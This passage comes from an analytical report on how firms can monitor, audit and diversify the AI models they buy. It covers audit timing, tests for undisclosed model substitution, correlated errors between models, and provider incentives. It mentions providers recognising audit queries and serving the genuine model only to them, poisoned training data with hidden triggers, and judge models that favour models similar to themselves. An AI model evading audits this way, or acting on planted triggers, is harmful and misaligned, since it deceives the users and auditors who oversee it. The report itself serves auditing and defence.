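One firm's monitor helps all ten firms only if that firm tells the others about the fault or the provider repairs it for everyone. If the firm instead quietly stops using the model, its monitor protects nobody else. If a monitor costs 120 and is worth 200 to each firm, all ten then buy one and spend 1,200 in total, when a single monitor could have protected them all for 120 if its findings were shared. A firm may have a reason to keep quiet if the provider's other customers are its competitors.

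Telling the provider may not be enough either. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose a provider acts only when two firms report the same fault. A monitor is then worth 200 to a firm if exactly one other firm has one, and nothing if no other firm or two others do. There are two kinds of equilibrium, one with no monitors and one with exactly two. If a trade association paid for the first monitor, a second firm would have a reason to buy one, but a third would not. Tipping can therefore return in a limited form when a provider needs several reports before it acts.

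### Checking without knowing whether anything is wrong

A firm often has to decide when to pay for a check without any sign of trouble to guide it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this situation as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by paying for a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it is in control, minus the cost of its moves.

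The game was designed mainly to model hacking, but van Dijk and colleagues also apply it to cloud services. The provider moves by secretly lowering the quality of its service, and the customer, who is the defender, moves by carrying out an audit that forces the provider to restore the promised quality.

Suppose an audit costs the customer as much as one day of good service is worth, and a downgrade costs the provider as much as two days of substandard service save it. If both act at regular intervals, each from a random starting point, then in equilibrium the customer audits every 4 days, the provider downgrades every 8, and the service is below standard a quarter of the time. If an audit instead costs as much as four days of good service are worth, the customer audits only every 16 days, and the service is below standard three quarters of the time. In the first case, downgrades cost the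 provider as much as they save. If the customer in that case committed to auditing slightly more often than every 4 days, the provider would do best never to downgrade.

Auditing on a regular timetable fails against a provider that can recognise audits, because the provider can lower quality straight after each one. Van Dijk and colleagues show that suitably random intervals remove this advantage. This matters in practice because an AI provider receives every query an auditor sends, and so may be able to recognise an audit.

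Most of the known faults at AI providers were accidents, and the timing of a software bug does not depend on anyone's schedule. The same formulas apply if faults arrive at a fixed rate. Suppose a fault occurs every 200 days, lasts until the next audit, and makes the service worthless in the meantime. If an audit again costs one day's worth of service, a customer does best to audit every 20 days, losing 5% of the service's value to faults and spending another 5% on audits. If ten customers shared the cost and the provider repaired the fault for all of them, they would audit about every 6 days and lose only 1.6% to faults.

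FlipIt therefore predicts that when a provider's faults rarely show, they last about half the time between checks, and that the cost of a check largely determines this duration. Its assumption about what follows a check is optimistic, because an audit in the game automatically restores the service, while a real audit produces only evidence that something may be wrong.

### A reputation that depends on the news

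Customers who cannot force a provider to maintain quality can still leave or pay less. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn model this in *Reputation for Quality* (2013). A firm decides at every moment whether to invest in quality. At random times its quality is reset, to high if the firm is investing then and to low if it is not. Buyers see neither the investment nor the quality, but they learn about quality from occasional public news. They pay according to how likely they think it is that quality is high.

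If news about a product can only be bad, such as a failure that a high-quality product never suffers, firms with good reputations have the most reason to invest because they have the most to lose. A firm that has already suffered a public failure may stop investing, because buyers expect it not to invest and no good news can arrive to change their minds.

If the only possible news is good, such as a success that a low-quality product never achieves, the incentive is reversed. Another success adds nothing to a perfect reputation, so a highly regarded firm stops investing in quality and starts again only when its reputation has fallen far enough.

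A provider whose faults seldom become public is in the bad-news case with very slow news. Suppose it earns 100 a year while buyers trust it and nothing after a public failure. Let quality change at a rate λ, let a low-quality product cause a public failure at a rate μ, and let r now stand for the rate at which the provider discounts future income. The provider invests as long as the yearly cost is below

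100 × k/(1 + k), where k = λμ/[r(r + λ + μ)].

If λ is once a year and r is 10% a year, the results are as follows.

| Average time before low quality causes a public failure | Most that the provider will pay for quality each year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 83 |
| 10 years | 45 |
| 100 years | 8 |

Low quality can cause users the same loss in all three rows. These figures probably overstate the incentive, since real customers face switching costs and would not all leave after one failure. Under the model, the effect of published tests could also depend on a provider's reputation. Tests that can only reveal faults would put pressure on providers with good reputations, while tests that can only confirm excellence would mostly motivate providers that are still building theirs.

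### Tests for undisclosed changes

Researchers have developed cheap ways to check whether a provider has changed a model or is serving a different model from the one it advertises. One common change is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. An auditor usually sees only the model's answers, which vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the tests compare patterns over many answers.

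Some tests compare a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures whether two sets of texts differ more from each other than each set differs within itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends ordinary-looking questions and ranks each answer against 100 answers from a local copy. If the models are the same, each answer is equally likely to have any rank.

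Other tests compare a model's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. Many providers do not reveal these probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts to which two answers are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can then make one of the answers stop appearing.

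A reseller can also swap one model for another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted models to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the most common picks differ from model to model.

| Test | Queries per check | Result in trials | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, comparing texts | 250 | Detected altered models 77% of the time in the median case | Samples from a trusted copy |
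| Zhu and colleagues, ranking answers | 100 | Detected 4-bit versions 39–64% of the time and 8-bit versions 5–13%, averaged over every possible share of substituted requests | The model's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tracking probabilities | 10 before and 10 after | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Word probabilities, available on 23% of the services checked |
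| Chauvin and colleagues, near-ties | 15 | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time | A prompt with a near-tie, found on 78% of the services checked |
| Miao and colleagues, random choices | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models | 5,000 answers from the genuine model |

These tests cost far less than the monitor in the ten-firm example. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with the probability method and about $2.20 a year with near-ties. One audit by Miao and colleagues' method costs less than five cents.

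Researchers found many differences when they applied such tests to commercial services. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. The probability method produced 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, nearly all of them in models with public weights. The near-tie method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. A provider's public log confirms one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The near-tie study left out more expensive models, so it provides little evidence about the leading ones.

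Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. Eleven of the 24 services they tested failed an identity check. A Gemini model that scored about 84% on medical questions through Google's own API scored about 37% through the resellers.

High accuracy in trials can hide a false-alarm problem. Miao and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag an honest service about one time in twenty. Honest service was only one of the sixteen cases in each average, so that error rate would lower the reported accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. A firm that audited an honest reseller every week could expect two or three false alarms a year. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, reports catching all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raising no false alarms in 16 honest cases,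 but 16 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

Honest providers also change settings that affect the answers. Adding a harmless instruction or shortening the length limit sometimes triggered Miao and colleagues' test although the model was the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes separating the two cases by how the answers change. A change of settings tends to shift all of them, while partial substitution adds a few that look very unlike the rest. Tests can also disagree about the same service. *AgentProv* (2026), which looks at how a model chooses among software tools, accepted seven of nine services as genuine, while Zhu's method accepted two and Gao's one, and nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

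Faults that affect few requests are harder to find. Anthropic's misrouting bug of 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If those requests were chosen independently, a check of 15 queries had an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and a single odd answer proves little. When the share reached 16%, the chance was 93%. Subtle changes to a model are also hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell the answers of quantised models from those of the originals, and the programs did no better than chance. They also point out that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They discuss secure hardware that could certify which model is running, but providers would have to install it.

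Acting on a detected change is harder than detecting it. None of these tests shows whether a change harms a particular user, and most cannot identify its cause. When the researchers who tracked probabilities asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. One firm's monitor is valuable to everyone if the provider repairs the fault, but the provider may not do so even when detection costs almost nothing.

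### Estimating p and tracing a loss

Kunreuther and Heal assume that firms know p. A user firm would have to estimate it from only the faults it noticed. If the chance of a fault in a given month is p and the firm notices a share d of faults, it can estimate only p × d from its records. One noticed fault in 50 months might mean that faults are rare and always visible, with p at 2%, or common and usually hidden, with p at 20% and d at 10%. A firm that assumes it notices every fault will spend too little in the second case, even if its choices affect nobody else.

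A period without observed faults is also weaker evidence of reliability when some faults go unnoticed. If every fault is visible, 30 months without an observed fault rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any p above about 9.5% a month. If only one fault in five is visible, the same record rules out only values above about 48%. A firm without a monitor may see no faults, conclude that it doesn't need one, and so never collect the evidence that could show it does.

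Two independent monitors can help separate p from d, through a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the first one's faults, so it probably caught about half of all faults, which puts the total near 20. If both monitors tend to miss the same faults, the true total is higher.

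Hidden faults weaken liability for similar reasons. Suppose a fault costs the ten firms 1,500 in total, but they can prove only one such fault in five. A provider liable for the whole loss then expects to pay 300 per fault and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. A court could multiply the damages by five, but it would need to know what share of faults goes unproved, which is as hard to learn as d.

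A test result that indicates substitution may not settle a claim. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a substituted model from a genuine one that the reseller has given a search tool or hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of it or of any intent to deceive. There may also be nobody to sue. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, and four of the 17 had closed by the end of the study.

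A firm that sends its provider the same few queries every day and keeps dated copies of the answers may later be able to show roughly when the model changed, even if it noticed nothing at the time. This would help with some claims, but the firm would still have to prove that the change caused its losses.

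## Estimating whether two AI models will fail together

The value of a fallback model depends on s, the share of the main model's failures in which the fallback also fails. A firm has to measure s because it can infer little about it from contracts and company names. Two providers that have never dealt with each other may sell models that share many faults.

### How separate providers come to share faults

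In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lists what two AI systems can have in common. Providers train on much of the same public text and code, so their models can learn the same mistakes. An attacker who plants false material in a popular source may also affect several models at once. Two models may descend from one base model or learn from the outputs of the same third model. Their developers may use similar tuning methods, and a firm that uses both models may give them the same instructions and tools. Buying from a second vendor removes only some of these links and usually leaves the shared training data in place.

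Outsiders often can't tell whether two models share an origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a public set of test results, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both failed on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Errors that match so closely suggest a common origin, though the test results can't show what it is.

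There is less evidence on tuning methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which of seven conditions might cause each of seven safety techniques to fail. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions would defeat several techniques at once, though their analysis is theoretical. This overlap matters because ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed under the same conditions.

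### Training on another model's outputs

OpenAI's goblin metaphors appeared openly in the answers that a later model learned from. Researchers have also tested whether a model can pick up a habit from outputs that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

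Cloud and colleagues called this transfer subliminal learning and found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their theoretical explanation was that training one model on another's outputs tends to move it toward the other if both started from the same weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) revised the finding in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small student models on number sequences and compared each with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the median margin by which these students beat their controls.

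| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Typical gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and a different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. Other results from 2026 agree only roughly with this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a Qwen model's numbers named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57–80% for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction.

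Even within one model family, the effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared when the student's background instructions changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer by retraining all the weights of one small model.

Number sequences are a severe test because they leave little room for meaning. Ordinary text, which is what providers mostly train on, transfers preferences between model families more readily, according to earlier work reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. These experiments establish a way that faults could spread between providers. However, the traits they transferred were preferences, such as a liking for cats, rather than errors in work tasks, and they did not measure how often two commercial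 models fail together for this reason.

### Outages and wrong answers

Two models can share outages without sharing errors, and vice versa. A firm that buys the same model from two hosts on separate clouds is well protected against a broken server but has almost no protection against the model's own mistakes. Buying two unrelated models that run in one data centre may let it catch many mistakes, but a power failure could still take down both services. Some faults fall between outages and model errors, such as Anthropic's 2025 misrouting bug, which hardly affected the same model on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

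Shared errors and joint outages need separate records. Accuracy tests score the answers that a working service returns, so they can't measure joint outages. To estimate those, a firm needs records of when each service was down. If two services are each down 1% of the time and their outages are independent, the outages overlap for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud they share, the overlap is at least 44 hours a year.

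### Measuring error correlation

Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same cases more often than chance would give. If the models fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the tasks, independent errors would make both fail on p₁ × p₂ of them. The usual measure, written ρ, compares the real share with that figure:

ρ = (share on which both fail − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

It is zero for independent errors, and it is one if the models fail on exactly the same tasks.

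Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so counting how often two models agree doesn't measure how often they fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of tasks by chance. The next table shows two models that each fail on 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions.

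| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 92.63% |
| One right, one wrong | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 2.63% |
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 95.25% |

Joint failures are more than ten times as common in the right-hand column, yet raw agreement is less than five points higher. Ranking pairs by raw agreement can also put them in the wrong order. For example, two models that each have 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 agree on 79% of questions, fewer than the two independent models in the table.

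A measure called error consistency corrects for chance. It takes the agreement observed beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides it by the most that could have been observed:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the correlated pair this is (0.9525 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.5, which equals ρ, as it always does when the two models are equally accurate. Goel and colleagues refined this measure into one they call CAPA. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that gives an answer 51% probability is treated differently from one that gives it 99%.

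A positive correlation between two models' failures does not prove common lineage, because it can also arise from differences in task difficulty. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, and two models each fail on 1% of them. The rest are hard, and each model fails on 41% of them. Within each group, the models' failures are independent. Each model fails on 5% of all tasks, but both fail on 1.7%, and the correlation is 0.30. Ghanem traces this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who made it about computer programs. Changing providers would not remove the part of the correlation that comes from task difficulty, and a firm with only easy tasks would not observe that part.

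### What a second model is worth

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of tasks, and a failed task costs a firm 1000. With one model, the firm expects to lose 50 per task. With two, it loses 1000 only when both fail, assuming it can tell which answer to use when only one is right.

| Error correlation | Both fail | Expected loss with two models | Saved by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
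| 0.25 | 1.44% | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 26.25 | 23.75 |
| 0.75 | 3.81% | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0 |

Adding a second model saves 47.5 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the second model costs 30 per task, it is worth buying when errors are independent but not when the correlation is 0.5. The break-even correlation is about 0.37. A buyer who wrongly assumes independence expects a total cost of 32.5, including the price of the second model. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected total is actually 56.25, which is more than the expected loss of 50 with one model. Since joint failures are rare on any one day, the buyer may take a long time to notice the mistake.

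A backup model that fails less often can be a better choice than one whose failures are less correlated with the main model's. Suppose one candidate fails on 10% of tasks and its failures have a correlation of 0.2 with the main model's, while another fails on 2% with a correlation of 0.3. The first would fail together with the main model on 1.8% of tasks, and the second on only 1.0%.

### How similar real models' errors are

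Kim and colleagues used three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and one, called Helm, with 71. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. When both models in a pair got a leaderboard question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the larger leaderboard. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% on Helm and about 13% on the larger leaderboard.

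After allowing for other characteristics, models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the larger leaderboard. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation increased the match by more than 5 points, over twice the effect of a shared company. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency in 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Errors were more alike in the more accurate groups, even after the correction for chance.

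Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this pattern, because two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong, but they probably don't explain all of it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Removing the 5.5% of reference answers that the researchers flagged as doubtful changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

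Better models can make more similar errors and still fail together less often, because each makes fewer errors. Two models that each fail on 20% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, fail together on 8.8% of tasks. If each fails on 5% of tasks and the correlation is 0.5, they fail together on 2.6%. However, the share of the main model's errors that the second model can catch falls from 56% to 47.5%.

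If accurate models resemble one another regardless of who makes them, a firm may gain little from choosing a different company. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They trained two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

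| Test | Correlation within a model family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, the other kind | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Correlation is slightly lower across model families than within them in every case. If Chen's cross-family figures applied to the firm in the example, the second model would save it 26 to 29 per task, slightly less than the price of 30. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one kind of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% across with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm learns far more by testing its own pair than by looking up who made each model.

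Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of k correlated models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

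Adding more such models to the panel could never raise the result above about 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Chen proves that with three or more models, even exact pairwise correlations don't determine the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail on 5% of tasks and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three may then fail together on anything from 0.25% to 2.63% of tasks, so adding the third model to the other two might remove nine tenths of the remaining loss or none of it. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17. That was about two and a half times the number predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations, though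 17 cases leave a wide margin of error.

### Diversity that helps despite correlation

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

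Yet combining the programs by majority vote reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, while a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups never failed, but this figure doesn't measure diversity alone, because a group always succeeds if two of its members never fail.

Other studies find smaller gains. Chen compared three answers from the single best model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group's errors were less correlated (0.42 instead of 0.80), and it answered about 2.7 percentage points more questions correctly. Mixing models of unequal quality lowered accuracy, because two weaker models could outvote a better one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least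 one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

Firms may be able to look for diversity without scoring any answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Replies with similar structure compress better as a pair. Models that differed more on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

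### What a comparison of answers can reveal

A firm that runs two models may have a person review only the cases where their answers differ. This catches only the errors that the models do not share. With the 5% error rates above, it catches 95% of the main model's errors if the two models' errors are independent and 47.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

The correlated pair will also look better because it disagrees on 4.75% of yes-or-no questions, half as often as the independent pair, so the firm has fewer alarms and less checking to do. Two independent models that each fail on only 2.4% of questions would disagree equally often, but they would both be wrong on 0.06% of questions, compared with 2.63% for the correlated pair. The firm can't distinguish these two situations by counting disagreements.

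When a question has many possible wrong answers, two failing models may give different ones, and comparing their answers then catches the failure. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as they did for Kim and colleagues' pairs on Helm, the comparison misses the failure on about 1.6% of tasks instead of 2.63%.

Measured rates of false agreement can be high. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In three of Gorbett and colleagues' sets of claims, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. In a set of simple factual statements, the rate was under 3%.

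Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no answer key. The firm asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they share an error, because the two claims can't both be true. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On the same three sets of claims, it could certify only 2–11% of what the models agreed on as false.

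Asking one model to grade the other has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A program that runs the code or verifies the arithmetic can be a more independent check for the kinds of error it covers.

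### A practical estimate

A firm can estimate the value of a second model from its own work:

1. Draw a random sample of recent tasks and run both models on them, with the instructions and tools that the firm really uses.
2. Have someone who has not seen either model's answer establish the correct one.
3. Count the tasks on which only the main model fails, only the second fails, and both fail.
4. Repeat this whenever either provider updates its model, and when a test for undisclosed changes raises an alarm.

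The saving from a second model is the share of tasks on which only the main model fails, multiplied by the loss from a failure. In the example that is 2.375% of 1000, or 23.75, and the firm doesn't need to calculate a correlation. The models disagree on every task where only the main one fails, so the firm can estimate the saving by checking only the disagreements, which would be about 48 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. To estimate the loss that remains with two models, it must also check a sample of the answers on which they agree.

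The firm needs a fairly large sample. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% margin of error puts the saving between about 14 and 33, so the firm can't tell whether a price of 30 is too high. With 4,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 19 to 28.5, which is entirely below 30, so the firm can decline to pay that price.

Scoring mistakes raise the estimated correlation. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, two independent models with 5% error rates appear to have a correlation of about 0.14. This is one reason to recheck joint failures before attributing them to the models.

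Rare, severe failures are the hardest to estimate. A firm needs about 3,000 tasks without a joint failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that joint failures occur less than once in 1,000 tasks, and about 30,000 for once in 10,000. Even that rate may be too high if one joint failure could ruin the firm. Results on ordinary tasks are also a poor guide to how often models will fail together under deliberate attack. An input designed to fool one model may also fool related models, and poisoned training data may have no effect until someone uses the phrase that triggers it.

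Old estimates of whether two models will fail together are unreliable if a firm doesn't know how the models were built and trained. A provider may start training on a rival's outputs, or move its product to the rival's base model without announcing it, and two models that used to fail separately may then fail together. A firm that measured the pair last year would not learn of the change from the providers' names or its own contracts.

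Public benchmarks cost less than a firm's own test, but they can make joint failure look too rare. If the questions were in both models' training data, both will do better on them than on new work. Multiple-choice questions can have the same effect. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the models chose from a list of options, they never all got the same question wrong, partly because in a large group at least one usually guesses correctly. When they had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong.

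## Working out who has a reason to pay for protection

Once a user firm has measured how much a second model saves it, it can decide how much to spend on a fallback. A fallback limits the damage from a provider's fault, but only the provider can remove the fault. The provider therefore makes the most important decision about protection, even though it may bear little of the loss, so an analyst has to recalculate the incentives from the provider's side.

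### A repair that only the provider can make

Suppose a provider's model has a fault with a 0.1 chance of costing each of ten user firms 1000. Removing the fault saves the firms 0.1 × 10 × 1000 = 1000 in expected losses and costs the provider 400, so the repair is worth making overall. But the provider gains only the share of this benefit it can recover through higher fees or by keeping customers who would otherwise have left. If it recovers 20%, it gains 200 and declines to spend 400. It would need to recover more than 40% to profit from the repair.

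Users may also fail to notice most of the improvement. If they notice only 30% of it, they value the repair at 300, and a provider that recovers 20% of that value gains 60.

When users can see the full benefit, they could pay for the repair themselves. If each firm paid a little over 20, together they would cover the provider's shortfall of 200, and each would still be almost 60 better off. Even three firms could pay the whole shortfall and still gain slightly. The obstacle is free riding, because a firm benefits from the repair whether or not it pays, as with a monitor whose findings everyone receives.

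The ten firms cannot strike such a bargain when they perceive only 30% of the benefit, because together they value the repair at less than it costs. They won't pay without better evidence about the model. A firm that wrongly believes its fallback fails independently of the main model will also undervalue the repair.

The provider's incentive grows with the number of users, because the repair costs 400 however many firms benefit. If the provider gains 20 per user from the repair, it makes the repair when it has more than 20 users. If users perceive only 30% of the benefit, it needs at least 67 users. In the standard game's computer network, by contrast, each firm was less willing to pay for protection when more firms were unprotected.

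### One provider and several competing firms

The 20% in this example is an assumption. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives the provider's share from a model in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money or reputation, but in the basic model they cost the provider nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

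1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Each provider–firm pair divides the gain from working together, taking the other firms' fees as given. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power, φ. The provider spends its safety budget before it bargains, so the firms don't need to reimburse it, and it receives only a share of what a safer model is worth to them. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they negotiate one at a time, and none can commit the others.

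In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up the difference when the provider falls short of it. The provider's data are less relevant to a firm's work than the firm's own data, so n units of the provider's data are worth only n^ρ units of the firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten firms have a target of 8, and ρ and φ are both 0.5. Each unit of data costs 1, the firms pay a flat subscription, and the model starts with one free unit of safety. These illustrative numbers are not Tsoy's.

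| | Provider's level, n | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider invests nothing | 1 | 1 | 7 | 70 |
| Provider's own choice | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 60.25 |
| Lowest total cost | 25 | 5 | 3 | 54 |

Safety reaches 8 in every row. The provider invests far too little, so the firms duplicate work, but accidents do not increase. If the firms could not train the model further, the provider's underinvestment would leave them with a less safe model.

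Tsoy finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage charges raise the firms' running costs and leave less profit to share.

Competition pushes the firms' own spending in the other direction. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain and ignores the rivals' loss, much as two competing shops may each spend too much on a fallback. In Tsoy's model, a cut in one firm's accident costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

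(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones. With ten firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 4. If doubling the safety data halves the accidents, each firm's target is then twice the level that maximises industry profit, which is the combined profit of the firms and the provider.

Industry profit is a poor standard for judging safety because it ignores customers. Tsoy also calculates a measure of market welfare that includes what customers gain from buying the firms' products. By that measure, the same ten firms exceed the best level by only about 3%. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the firms may be investing too little where more safety work could prevent much of that harm.

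The provider isn't certain to underinvest either. If it invests so much that the firms add nothing, it can invest more than is best for the industry, because each firm will pay extra for a safer model to keep up with its rivals. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors, whose frequency falls smoothly as training data increase and whose cost grows in proportion to use. It suits problems such as bad advice and offensive answers, but it cannot show whether a provider would pay to prevent a failure that could ruin many of its users. The provider might go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. A provider worth 5,000 therefore has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs its users 5,000 or 50,000.

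### When a weak safety rule makes a product less safe

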